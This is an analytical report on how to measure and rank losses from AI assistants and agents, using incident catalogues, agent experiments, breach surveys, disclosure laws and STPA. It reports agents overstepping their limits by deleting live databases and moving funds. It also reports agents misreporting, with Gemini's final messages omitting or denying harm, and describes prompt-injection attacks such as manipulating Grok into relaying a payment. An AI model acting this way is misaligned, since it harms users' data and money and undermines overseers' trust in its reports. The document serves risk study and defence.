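Suppose the coding agent at Dunmore Pumps, the invented manufacturer, performs 1,000 tasks a month and takes the harmful step in 25 per cent of the tasks that meet a hazard. Assume also that no safeguard would stop it. Dunmore should then expect an accident about every two months if one task in 500 meets the hazard, but only about every 17 years if one in 50,000 does. The ROGUE-AI experiment helps to estimate the 25 per cent, but not the other quantities.

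Commercial products may also behave differently from the simplified agent in the experiment. Wang and colleagues ran ten of the destructive replications in Claude Code and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, with approval requests turned off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same scenario, in which the agent copied placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals. In the Replit scenario, both products stopped to ask for permission.

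### Rules, warnings and approval

The Replit and PocketOS agents both had instructions not to take destructive actions. Wang and colleagues tested how much such instructions help, using replications, mostly of accidents, in which each model had already caused harm at least twice. The models caused harm in 85 to 98 per cent of sessions when nothing was changed, and still did so in 67 to 80 per cent when the user's message restated the rule.

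A specific warning worked better. When each tool output included a note naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would wipe the live database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The other models still caused harm in up to 62 per cent of sessions. An organisation can write such a note only if it already knows about the hazard, and in Replit's case, anyone who knew about it could have separated the databases instead.

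Requiring approval prevented all the harm in the replications that tested it, but the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for. A real user may be less careful or less well informed. Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it, saw the agent announce the "destroy" command and still let it run. An approval request that showed only the command might not have saved the course platform, but one that listed the live systems to be deleted would have had a better chance.

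### What an accident reveals about a compromise

If an agent can delete a database by mistake, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to make it do the same. An accident is therefore evidence of how much damage a compromise could cause, even though it provides none about how likely an attack is. The four cases differ in what the same access would have offered an attacker:

| Case | Access involved | Documented loss | What an attacker could have done with it |
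|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Live database | Temporary deletion | Copied or quietly altered the records instead of deleting them |
| DataTalks.Club | Tools that managed the live cloud systems | A day's outage and a higher cloud bill | Destroyed the platform deliberately |
| PocketOS | Token for the whole Railway account | About three days without recent bookings | Attacked everything in the account, including other projects |
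| Lobstar Wilde | Wallet with no effective transfer limit | Tokens valued at about $441,000 | Sent the holding to a wallet of the attacker's choice |

Attackers have already caused similar losses. After the Nx theft, they used stolen cloud access to shut down one company's production databases, much as Claude Code destroyed Grigorev's. The person who manipulated Grok and Bankrbot obtained a cryptocurrency transfer broadly similar to Lobstar Wilde's. In both pairs of cases, the victim's loss did not depend on whether anyone had intended it.

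An attack may do more damage than these accidents did. The owners in these four cases soon noticed that something was wrong, and none of the agents was trying to hide a theft or prevent recovery. An attacker could copy the data before deleting it, look for other backups or wait until a deletion would do the most harm. But an attacker might not control the agent for long enough to use all of its access, so the likely loss may be smaller than the worst possible one.

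The recoveries also depended on backups that the agents could not reach. Amazon held a backup that Grigorev could not see, and Railway held copies away from the deleted volume. Dunmore can prepare for both accidents and attacks by testing a restore of the order database from a copy that the coding agent's credentials cannot delete. Grigorev now runs a restore test every night and keeps additional backups outside Terraform's control.

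## Breach surveys, cost studies and monitoring of attacks

Case collections include only publicly known events. Surveys can also include unannounced breaches that companies report to researchers in confidence, and their figures are much higher. In IBM's 2026 study, 21 per cent of breached organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. In a survey for the software company Gravitee, 88 per cent of firms had experienced or suspected an incident involving an AI agent. Neither figure measures the share of companies that lost something because an outsider compromised their assistant or agent.

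### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI and unapproved chatbots

IBM (2026) reports separately on attacks against an organisation's AI and attacks in which criminals used AI of their own. A third group concerns shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval. All three became more common between IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 study, which a law firm summarises in Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026):

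| Group | Typical event | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the organisation's AI | An attacker gets in through a plug-in connected to a model | 13% | 21% |
| Attack with the criminal's AI | A criminal imitates an executive's voice | 16% | About 25% |
| Shadow AI | An employee gives company data to an unapproved chatbot | 20% | 43% |

Only the first group covers attacks on the victim's own AI. In the second, deepfake impersonation made up 45 per cent of the attacks. A breach that an organisation reported to Spain's data protection agency in September 2026 also belongs in the second group, because the agent was the attacker's tool.

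Shadow AI often involves no attacker, but it can overlap with attacks on AI applications. For example, Vercel could reasonably report its breach through Context.ai as either or both.

IBM says attacks using AI grew by 56 per cent, but it reported them as a share of breaches in 2025 and as a share of *malicious* breaches in 2026. If the 2025 figure included accidental breaches, the change of denominator explains part of the growth. Attacks using AI cost an average of about $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) wrongly gives the higher figure as the overall average in its headline.

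### How IBM counts a breach

The Ponemon Institute, a research company, carries out the study for IBM. According to Claims Journal (2026), it interviewed more than 3,550 security and senior business leaders at 602 organisations. All 602 had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The 21 per cent is therefore a share of breached organisations, and the study doesn't show how many others had no breach. As a hypothetical example, if one company in ten had a qualifying breach each year, about 2 per cent of all companies would have one that targeted their AI.

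IBM's definition of a breach is also broad. In the 2025 report, it covers any event in which confidential records are "potentially put at risk", so nobody need have taken them. That report has the most detail on consequences. About 78 of its 600 organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and they could name more than one result:

| Consequence | Share of the 78 | Approximate number of organisations |
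|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to sensitive data | 31% | 24 |
| Operational disruption | 31% | 24 |
| Loss of data integrity | 29% | 23 |
| Financial loss | 23% | 18 |
| Reputational damage | 17% | 13 |

About 4 per cent of the breached organisations said they had an AI incident in which attackers reached sensitive data, and 3 per cent said they had one that cost them money. These figures are much closer to the losses in the public record than the headline figure is.

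The answers about causes are less convincing. About 13 of the 78 organisations (17 per cent) reported prompt injection in 2025. The ROGUE-AI catalogue found only 2 prompt injections that caused harm in the wild in almost two years. Some of the 13 may well have suffered losses that never became public. But more organisations (24 per cent) reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data from its answers. None of the documented thefts through Drift, Klue, Nx or postmark-mcp involved that technique. The interviewees included chief executives and heads of finance, and some may have chosen the term that sounded closest to what had happened.

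In 2026 the most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27 per cent) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI (also 27 per cent). This is easier to believe, because a company can usually tell that someone misused a connection, and the thefts through Drift and Klue followed the same pattern. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) likewise attributes many of these breaches to weaknesses around the model.

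The most quoted finding is that 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. This is weaker evidence of a link between missing controls and breaches than it appears, because only 40 per cent of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so most of those without an AI-related breach may have lacked them too. A company that has just had a breach is also more likely to decide that its controls weren't proper.

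The question about shadow AI is even less specific. In 2025 it read "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" An organisation could answer yes even if the incident was unrelated to the breach Ponemon was studying. IBM nevertheless described the result as 20 per cent of breaches.

IBM warns that its sample changes each year and that, because the sampling was not scientific, nobody can calculate margins of error. The rise from 13 to 21 per cent probably reflects a real increase, since more organisations now have AI to attack, but the size of that increase is uncertain.

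### What the cost figures include

IBM's average costs are mainly what this field would call secondary losses. Ponemon asks interviewees to estimate four kinds of cost:

- detecting and investigating the breach
- notifying customers and regulators
- helping customers afterwards, including legal costs and fines
- lost business, including downtime and customers who leave

No cost category covers money sent to a thief, so the payment that Grok relayed would add little or nothing to the total. The 2025 study also covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, which would exclude a case where a hijacked assistant disclosed one valuable contract.

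In the 2025 study, breaches that targeted an organisation's AI cost an average of $4.46 million, about the same as the average for all breaches. The overall 2025 average is calculated from IBM's 2026 figure of $4.99 million, which was 12 per cent higher than the year before.

The 2026 figures appear to show a difference. According to Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million and those without it $4.70 million. If these two groups make up the whole sample, their sizes follow from the overall average:

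share involving AI = (4.99 − 4.70) / (5.33 − 4.70) ≈ 46 per cent

That is more than twice the 21 per cent of organisations that reported an attack on their AI. The group "involving AI" therefore probably includes cases of shadow AI, attackers' use of AI, or both, so the $630,000 difference is not the added cost of a compromised assistant.

IBM also gives an average of $5.89 million for breaches involving prompt injection. This figure covers the whole cost of each breach and probably comes from few cases. If prompt injection had the same share of AI-related breaches as in 2025, about 21 organisations would have reported it. American breaches cost an average of $11.5 million, and American organisations made up 11 per cent of the 2025 sample, so a group of 21 would normally include two or three of them. Five American organisations would be enough to produce an average of about $5.9 million,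 even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost.

### Verizon's confirmed breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) defines a breach much more strictly, as an incident with "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" of data to someone not entitled to it. The telecommunications company combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and law enforcement agencies. The report covers more than 31,000 security incidents in the year to 31 October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were breaches.

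Verizon's breach records would be the better source for the share of breaches that involve a compromised assistant if Verizon sorted them that way. Instead, it classifies what attackers affected as servers, people, networks, user devices or media. A stolen mailbox would look much the same in these categories whether the thief used a password or sent a prompt injection to the owner's assistant.

The report does cite the Drift theft, as an example of a third-party breach. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. It attributes many such incidents in the cloud to weak authentication and excessive permissions. For Drift's customers, "third-party breach" is a more useful description than "AI breach" because it identifies the access the thief used. But the report groups AI vendors with other third parties, so readers can't tell how much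 of the 48 per cent involved AI vendors.

Verizon covers staff use of AI with separate data from tools that monitor company devices for data leaving the organisation. Uploads to unapproved AI services were the third most common non-malicious insider action these tools detected, and their share had grown fourfold in a year. Among more than 858,000 such events, source code was the most common material, and research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 per cent.

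In these cases, data reached an AI provider that the employer had not approved. This breaches company policy, and Verizon treats the cases as possible leaks, but it doesn't show that a competitor or criminal saw the data. The company is still at risk because it has no contract governing what the provider keeps. Restricting what an approved assistant can read would not reduce this risk, and might increase it if staff turned to other tools.

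Verizon's full 2026 report found that 45 per cent of employees regularly use AI on company devices, whether or not the company has approved it. Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), confuses this with another finding and reports that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45 per cent. The finding closest to that claim is that 67 per cent of AI users on company devices used accounts that did not belong to the company, down from 72 per cent.

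### The 88 per cent survey

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing APIs (the connections that agents use to reach other programs), announced that 88 per cent of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or data privacy incident in the previous twelve months. In the same announcement, it estimated that 1.5 million agents at large American and British firms were at risk of "going rogue".

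Shadow AI Watch (2026) describes two samples behind Gravitee's research. One had 919 participants in leadership and technical roles. For the other, the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain. Gravitee's announcement mentions only the executives, so the 88 per cent figure probably comes from them.

Executives can answer this question truthfully and still produce a very high figure. Suppose the coding agent at Dunmore Pumps, the invented manufacturer, opens a folder of personnel records while looking for a configuration file. A developer notices and reports it, but the logs don't show whether the agent sent anything out. Dunmore's technology chief would have to answer yes to Gravitee's question, because someone suspected a privacy incident. Ponemon would not interview Dunmore unless the event counted as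 a breach. Verizon would not count it as a breach without a confirmed disclosure, and the incident registries would have no record of it.

The question also concerns the whole firm over a whole year, so the chance of a yes rises quickly with the number of agents. If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *q* of causing at least one suspicion during the year, the share of firms answering yes is:

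1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

For a firm with 40 agents and a *q* of 5 per cent, this is 87 per cent, even if all of those suspicions are wrong.

Other surveys from 2026 show how much the wording matters. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports an almost identical figure from a different survey, by the software company AvePoint. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published two more surveys five days apart. Zenity, whose researchers attacked Copilot Studio, commissioned the one in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the other. The technology publication VentureBeat also ran a survey.

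| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AvePoint | At least one agent-related security breach | 88.4% |
| Gravitee | An experienced or suspected security or privacy incident | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 21 April | Agent-related incidents | 65% |
| VentureBeat | A confirmed incident or a near miss | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 16 April | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |

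Real differences between companies are unlikely to explain the range of 47 to 88 per cent. VentureBeat's result is the most informative because it separates confirmed incidents (18 per cent) from near misses caught before harm occurred (36 per cent). If Gravitee's figure had the same mix, about 29 per cent of firms would have had a confirmed incident. Those firms might not all have had losses, since an agent can exceed its permissions without disclosing or destroying anything.

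Gravitee's survey is reasonable evidence that technology executives are worried about their agents and often can't tell what the agents have done. Gravitee and several of the other sponsors have a commercial interest in that worry, but the survey's question is a bigger problem. A survey that asked each firm what it had lost, and how it knew, would produce a smaller number and be much more useful.

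### Monitoring attempts

Monitoring records what attackers do, so it does not depend on what executives remember or suspect. To study prompt injection on the web, researchers can search for pages with hidden instructions to AI agents, as Zscaler did when it found sites meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. Such a page shows what the attacker wanted, but it causes a loss only if an agent reads it and obeys.

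Verizon has some evidence that AI assistants and agents are reading more web pages. Traffic from "fetchers", its term for programs that retrieve a page for a user or an agent, grew by about 4 per cent a month between May and December 2025, or roughly a third over the period. More visits give planted text more chances to reach a model, but the traffic figures don't measure how many models act on it, which depends on the product and its tools.

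The person who runs the agent is usually best placed to see that last step. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception because payments are public. If a malicious page gives a wallet address, a researcher can check whether the wallet has received money, although a person rather than an agent may have sent it. Outsiders have no such record for pages that try to obtain a password or a document.

AI companies can also monitor malicious use by their own customers. Verizon analysed Anthropic's data on 793 malicious users the company had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user had sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and less than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved rare techniques. Anthropic rated 99 per cent of the users as medium or low risk.

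These figures cover requests for help, and many of the attacks may have failed or never taken place. Phishing accounted for 44 per cent of the AI-assisted methods of getting into a victim's systems, yet its share of initial access in Verizon's breach data stayed at 16 per cent. The figures are also of little use for measuring attacks on agents, because Anthropic sorted the requests using ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attack techniques, and Verizon does not report how many users wanted to hijack somebody else's assistant.

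### What each method can measure

Legal notifications also provide counts of breaches, and are usually the best source for the number of people affected. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found 1,969 breaches in notifications from the first half of 2026. It classed 58 per cent as hacking, while 34 per cent had no disclosed cause. A breach involving a hijacked assistant could be in either group. The breaches affected about 343 million people, but 275 million of them were in a single breach at Instructure, which makes the Canvas teaching software. An average would represent neither that breach nor the others, and IBM's limits on breach size would exclude the Instructure breach.

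| Method | Frequency | Type of loss | Size of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's interviews | Share of breached organisations, with no margin of error | Victims' own descriptions | Average cost of a whole breach, mostly response and lost business |
| Verizon's case data | Trends among breaches known to its contributors | Confirmed disclosure, alteration or interruption, but not by AI product | No figure for compromised assistants in its main categories |
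| Surveys such as Gravitee's | Share of firms that had or suspected an incident | Usually not separated from near misses | None |
| Monitoring | Number of attempts that the monitor can see | What the attacker wanted | None, unless the result is visible, as with some cryptocurrency payments |
| Legal notifications | Number of breaches that the law requires organisations to report | Mainly personal data | Number of people affected |

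No row gives the yearly chance that a company will suffer a loss through a compromised assistant, and combining rows doesn't produce one. Dunmore could multiply Gravitee's 88 per cent by IBM's $5.89 million and get an expected loss of about $5.2 million a year, but the 88 per cent includes suspicions that came to nothing, and the $5.89 million is an average for organisations that had already suffered a substantial breach. A firm of 300 people that budgeted on that basis would probably spend far too much, and it still wouldn't know whether to start with the assistant that can reach the bank's website or the agent that can wipe the order database.

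## Losses the public record misses

An incident registry includes a loss only if someone notices it, links it to an AI system and makes it public, and the registry's compilers find the report. People usually notice deleted data sooner than copied data, so public counts probably understate theft more than destruction. Nobody has measured by how much, and a fairly small difference in undercounting could change which type of loss looks more common. Disclosure laws make only some of the missing losses public.

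### Why some losses stay hidden

Copying data is harder to notice than deleting it because the original stays in place. When an agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the rental firms that used PocketOS found out when customers arrived for their cars. Users of postmark-mcp, however, saw their email go out normally while the attacker received a copy. Most of the major organisations that Wiz contacted after the Nx attack had not known about their exposure.

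The agent's own account may not reveal the harm. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A user who relied on that message would often have had no reason to check further.

A company that discovers a loss may fear lawsuits or losing customers if it discloses it, whereas a security researcher gains reputation, and perhaps clients, by publishing. Some victims do publish, but they may not be typical. Cloudflare had customers to warn, Grigorev had a newsletter, and Crane had a complaint about PocketOS's hosting company. A company without such a reason to publish can restore its backup without disclosing the loss.

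The public record also misses successful defences because, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report when controls work. Suppose the mail filter at Dunmore Pumps, the invented manufacturer, stops 200 malicious emails and lets one through. A registry might record the failure but would not record the 200 successes, so nobody could use it to judge the filter. Kumar and colleagues also searched in English, so they may have missed events that only the local press covered.

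The overlap between two incident databases can't be used to estimate how many thefts were never publicised, because both databases rely on public reports. The Carnegie Mellon team found 16 agent incidents in one database, 20 in another and 6 in both. If each database had sampled the same incidents independently, the total would be about 16 × 20 / 6, or 53. Ecologists use this method to estimate a fish population, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Here, it could at best estimate the number of publicised incidents. Kumar and colleagues give the same warning about the 115 duplicates they merged.

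### How much depends on ten websites

Kumar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on a few publishers. Of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 81 (24 per cent) involve realized harm. When they removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 67 of 166 (40 per cent). Therefore, only 14 of the 170 records from those ten websites (8 per cent) involve realized harm.

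Removing the websites one at a time gives shares between 23 and 31 per cent, so no single website explains the whole change. The 24 per cent is also less precise than it looks, because records from the same website are not independent. Treating every record as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 20 to 29 per cent, while treating each website's records as a block widens it to 15 to 38 per cent.

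Removing a website discards its real losses along with its demonstrations, and unpublished losses are still missing. The 40 per cent is therefore not a better estimate of how often agents cause harm, and Kumar and colleagues do not present it as a correction.

### How the order of losses could reverse

The ROGUE-AI catalogue lists 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, most of which had no attacker. Of the 72, 32 involved lost data and 10 involved disclosed data.

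Now suppose that half of all deletions become public but only one disclosure in twenty does. These rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements. Dividing each count by its rate gives an estimated total:

deletions: 32 / 0.5 = 64

disclosures: 10 / 0.05 = 200

Disclosure is now about three times as common as deletion. More generally, if *p* is the share of deletions that become public and *q* the share of disclosures, the order reverses when 32/*p* is smaller than 10/*q*. That happens whenever *p*/*q* is greater than 3.2, so a deletion has to be more than 3.2 times as likely to become public as a disclosure. Only the ratio determines the order, although the totals depend on both rates:

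| Deletions that become public (assumed) | Disclosures that become public (assumed) | Estimated deletions | Estimated disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 64 | 20 |
| 50% | 15.6% | 64 | 64 |
| 50% | 5% | 64 | 200 |
| 5% | 5% | 640 | 200 |
| 2% | 5% | 1,600 | 200 |

The ratio seems likely to exceed 3.2 for thefts through a manipulated assistant, because the victim may see only a normal answer. This is less certain for agents' own mistakes. Some coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories, where anyone could find them. Many deletions are minor, and a developer who recovers a folder in ten minutes is unlikely to write about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about, which could favour dramatic deletions.

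The estimate of 200 would be rough even if the 5 per cent figure were correct. If 200 disclosures had occurred and each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the catalogue would usually contain between 4 and 16 of them. Each extra record would add 20 to the estimate. The calculation is therefore a reason to distrust the published order, but not to reverse it.

### What "no known exploitation" leaves open

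The same problem affects flaws with no known victims, such as EchoLeak, which Microsoft says nobody exploited. Let *μ* be the expected number of thefts through a flaw while it was open, and *d* the chance that any one theft becomes known. If thefts occur and come to light independently, the chance that none becomes known is about e^(−*μd*), which falls to 5 per cent when *μd* reaches 3. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a lack of known thefts therefore rules out only values of *μ* above 3/*d*.

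The limit is 6 if half of all thefts become known and 300 if one in a hundred does. No limit can be set without some estimate of *d*.

Calculating how frequently thefts occur also requires knowing how many organisations used the product and for how long. If each theft hit a different company, 300 thefts would affect 3 per cent of users if 10,000 companies used the product, but only 0.03 per cent if a million did.

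The true limit is even higher if the vendor's logs don't cover the whole period, because thefts during the missing months would go undiscovered.

### Which losses companies must disclose

Several laws require companies to report losses that they might prefer to keep quiet:

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data, to a data protection authority | Learning of a personal data breach that may put people at risk | Stolen prices, source code or money, if no personal data is involved |
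| US securities filing | Publicly traded companies, to investors | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material | Private companies and losses too small to matter to investors |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, usually to national authorities | A serious incident involving the system | Most office assistants and coding agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | A serious incident involving the model | Losses at companies that only use the model, if the provider never hears of them |
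| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products, to national response teams and the EU's cyber security agency | Learning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident | Accidents that involve no security failure |

As adopted in 2016, the EU's GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a breach. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 gives a company four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material. Neither deadline starts if nobody discovers the breach. GDPR notifications also go to a regulator, so they may never reach the public sources that registries search.

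Disclosure laws can also distort the public record. Kumar and colleagues cite a warning from the VERIS Community Database, a collection of publicly disclosed breaches, that legal requirements skew its contents. For example, a law that requires companies to report stolen personal data makes the theft of a customer list more likely to become public than the theft of a price list, regardless of which theft cost the victim more.

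Article 73 of the AI Act was meant to provide information about AI in particular. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it partly as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. But a report is due only after a serious incident. According to the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), this means an incident or malfunction that leads to one of the following:

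- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise triggers the duty only if it causes harm. Flaws such as EchoLeak therefore fall outside it unless somebody suffers harm of this kind.

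According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. On the most natural reading, Article 73 has little to apply to until those dates.

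Some systems will remain exempt even after those dates. The amended Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. A model that scores CVs would probably count as high-risk, but an assistant that summarises email usually would not.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim (2025), in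 *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI only in China and the EU.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring evidence of exploitation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited flaw and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The duty applies only to exploitation the manufacturer knows about, and it covers "products with digital elements", which fits a coding agent installed on a laptop more clearly than an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers.

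Suppose a stranger's email makes Dunmore's assistant send out the prices in a contract with a water company. Dunmore is privately owned, the contract contains no personal data, and the assistant is not a high-risk system. Even if Dunmore discovered the theft, none of the first three duties in the table would require a report. The assistant's vendor might have a duty to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, but only if the Act covered the product and the vendor learned what had happened. The loss could therefore stay out of the public record even if everyone obeyed the law.

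### What a report on an agent should contain

Even when a company files a report, it may leave out facts needed to understand the incident. Kumar and colleagues could not determine the agent's level of tool access in any of their 487 records. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely include the model's version, its standing instructions or the tool output just before the harmful action.

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a preliminary list of what to record when somebody compromises an agent. It draws on the views of 23 experts and includes entries on:

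- Memory: what the agent read and wrote, and where any outside data came from. This could reveal an instruction that an attacker planted weeks earlier.
- Tool calls: which tools the agent could use, which it did use, what it sent to them and what they returned.
- Delegation: which person or agent started the task, and whose identity and permissions the agent used for each action. For the payment that Grok relayed, this would trace the request from a stranger through Grok to Bankrbot.
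- Autonomy: how far the design allowed the agent to act alone, and how far it actually did. A product may normally require approval that the employee had turned off.

The list also covers messages between agents and a model's reasoning tokens. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store these records so that any change can be detected, because a compromised agent might alter its own logs.

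Companies would have to start keeping these records before anything went wrong. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify entries for tool calls, memory or delegation. The Omnibus has postponed those logging rules too. Six months may also be too short for a slow attack. The intruder who stole Drift's tokens entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, and the mass export of customer records followed in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have begun losing the earliest evidence in September, during the investigation.

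More detailed incident reports can expose more confidential information, since an agent's memory may include customers' messages, passwords and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the possibility that an attacker could cause an incident so that the mandatory report reveals a competitor's information. They suggest publishing only broad categories and keeping fuller versions for courts and for people trying to reproduce the incident. They have not settled which entries should be mandatory, and a long form could discourage companies from reporting.

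The proposed entries describe the agent and not the loss, because Pustozerova and colleagues intend them as additions to existing reporting schemes. Anyone measuring losses would also need to know what the victim lost, who bore the cost and how the victim determined both. Even a perfect form would not uncover thefts that companies never noticed, because it would improve only the reports they file.

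### Aviation's voluntary reports

Aviation has collected voluntary safety reports for decades. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report hazards and mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA combines several reports of the same event into one, as Kumar and colleagues do. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA also states that the collection cannot provide the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

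Such reports are useful even when they don't show how often a problem occurs. If a pilot reports nearly turning onto the wrong runway because two signs look alike, the airport can replace the signs without knowing how many other pilots have made the same mistake. Similarly, Railway extended its delay on deletions after the single PocketOS case.

Aviation rules also address victims' fear of speaking up. Pustozerova and colleagues point to a 2014 EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment. They suggest a similar approach for Article 73. It would probably produce more accounts of accidents like Grigorev's, in which the person responsible knows what happened. It would help less with thefts, because victims have to discover a theft before they can report it.

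Researchers can calculate aviation accident rates because crashes are hard to hide and authorities know roughly how many flights take place. If vendors published how many tasks their agents perform, researchers could calculate a rate for deletions too. Task counts would not be enough for thefts, because the number of known thefts would still depend on how hard somebody had looked.

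## Using the evidence to identify and rank hazards

A company that deploys an AI assistant has to identify the hazards and then decide which to address first. It needs a complete list because it won't guard against hazards it has missed. One demonstration, or a careful look at what an agent can access, is enough to add a hazard to the list. Ranking is harder because it also requires a rough idea of how often each hazard leads to a loss and how bad that loss would be.

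Three established methods use the record of incidents differently. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from losses and does not estimate likelihood. Threat-informed defence starts from the techniques that attackers use. Quantitative risk analysis estimates probabilities and revises them as incidents occur.

### STPA and likelihood

STPA has four steps, according to Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*. The invented manufacturer Dunmore Pumps could apply them to its coding agent as follows:

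1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. One loss is the destruction of dealers' orders, and one hazard is an agent that can delete the live order database.
2. Model the control structure, meaning who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. A developer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and the results return to the agent.
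3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in some circumstances. Deleting a table is harmless in a test database and unsafe in the live one.
4. Identify scenarios that explain how the unsafe action could happen. The agent might mistake the live database for a test copy, follow a malicious bug report or run a script with a side effect that nobody noticed.

None of these steps involves estimating how often anything happens, so Dunmore can list a hazard that has never caused a known loss anywhere, and the fourth step covers accidents and attacks together.

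The omission of likelihood is deliberate. According to the *STPA Handbook*, engineers very commonly cause accidents by identifying a danger and then dismissing it as too unlikely. The handbook advises against ignoring a hazard because of any estimate of its likelihood, formal or informal. It adds that incident reports cover only past events, and that engineers may since have fixed many of the causes.

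Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* gives examples from military projects. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated loss of communications as relatively unlikely, although this had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. In another project, a naval vessel collided with a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service. An STPA study had identified a similar scenario, but the project had ignored it.

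These examples show that official estimates can be badly wrong, but not that they are usually worthless. Leveson calls the evidence anecdotal, and she isn't a neutral judge because she developed STPA.

The difficulty for a small company is that STPA can produce a long list with no obvious order. Dunmore has six developers and cannot fix everything this month. Leveson's answer is to rank hazards by the severity of the loss and, in place of likelihood, by the strength of the controls that could prevent it. She suggests four levels, which would apply to Dunmore like this:

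| Level | Type of control | Example at Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Design eliminates the cause | Revoke the coding agent's credentials for the live database |
| 2 | Design makes the cause rarer or limits it | Give the agent credentials that can read the database but not change it |
| 3 | People or systems detect the problem and limit the damage | Restore the database from a backup that the agent cannot delete |
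| 4 (weakest) | Training and procedures only | Tell developers to check which database the agent is using |

Ranking hazards by the strength of their controls suits AI agents well, because a company can inspect its own controls but cannot see what attackers are planning. The code freeze at Replit existed only as an instruction, so it would have been at the weakest level. But Leveson's scale grades controls that a designer *could* add. For a system already in use, Dunmore should rank hazards by the controls it has now and use the ones it could add to decide what to change. The scale also gives two hazards with equal controls the same grade, even if criminals attempt one every day and have never tried the other.

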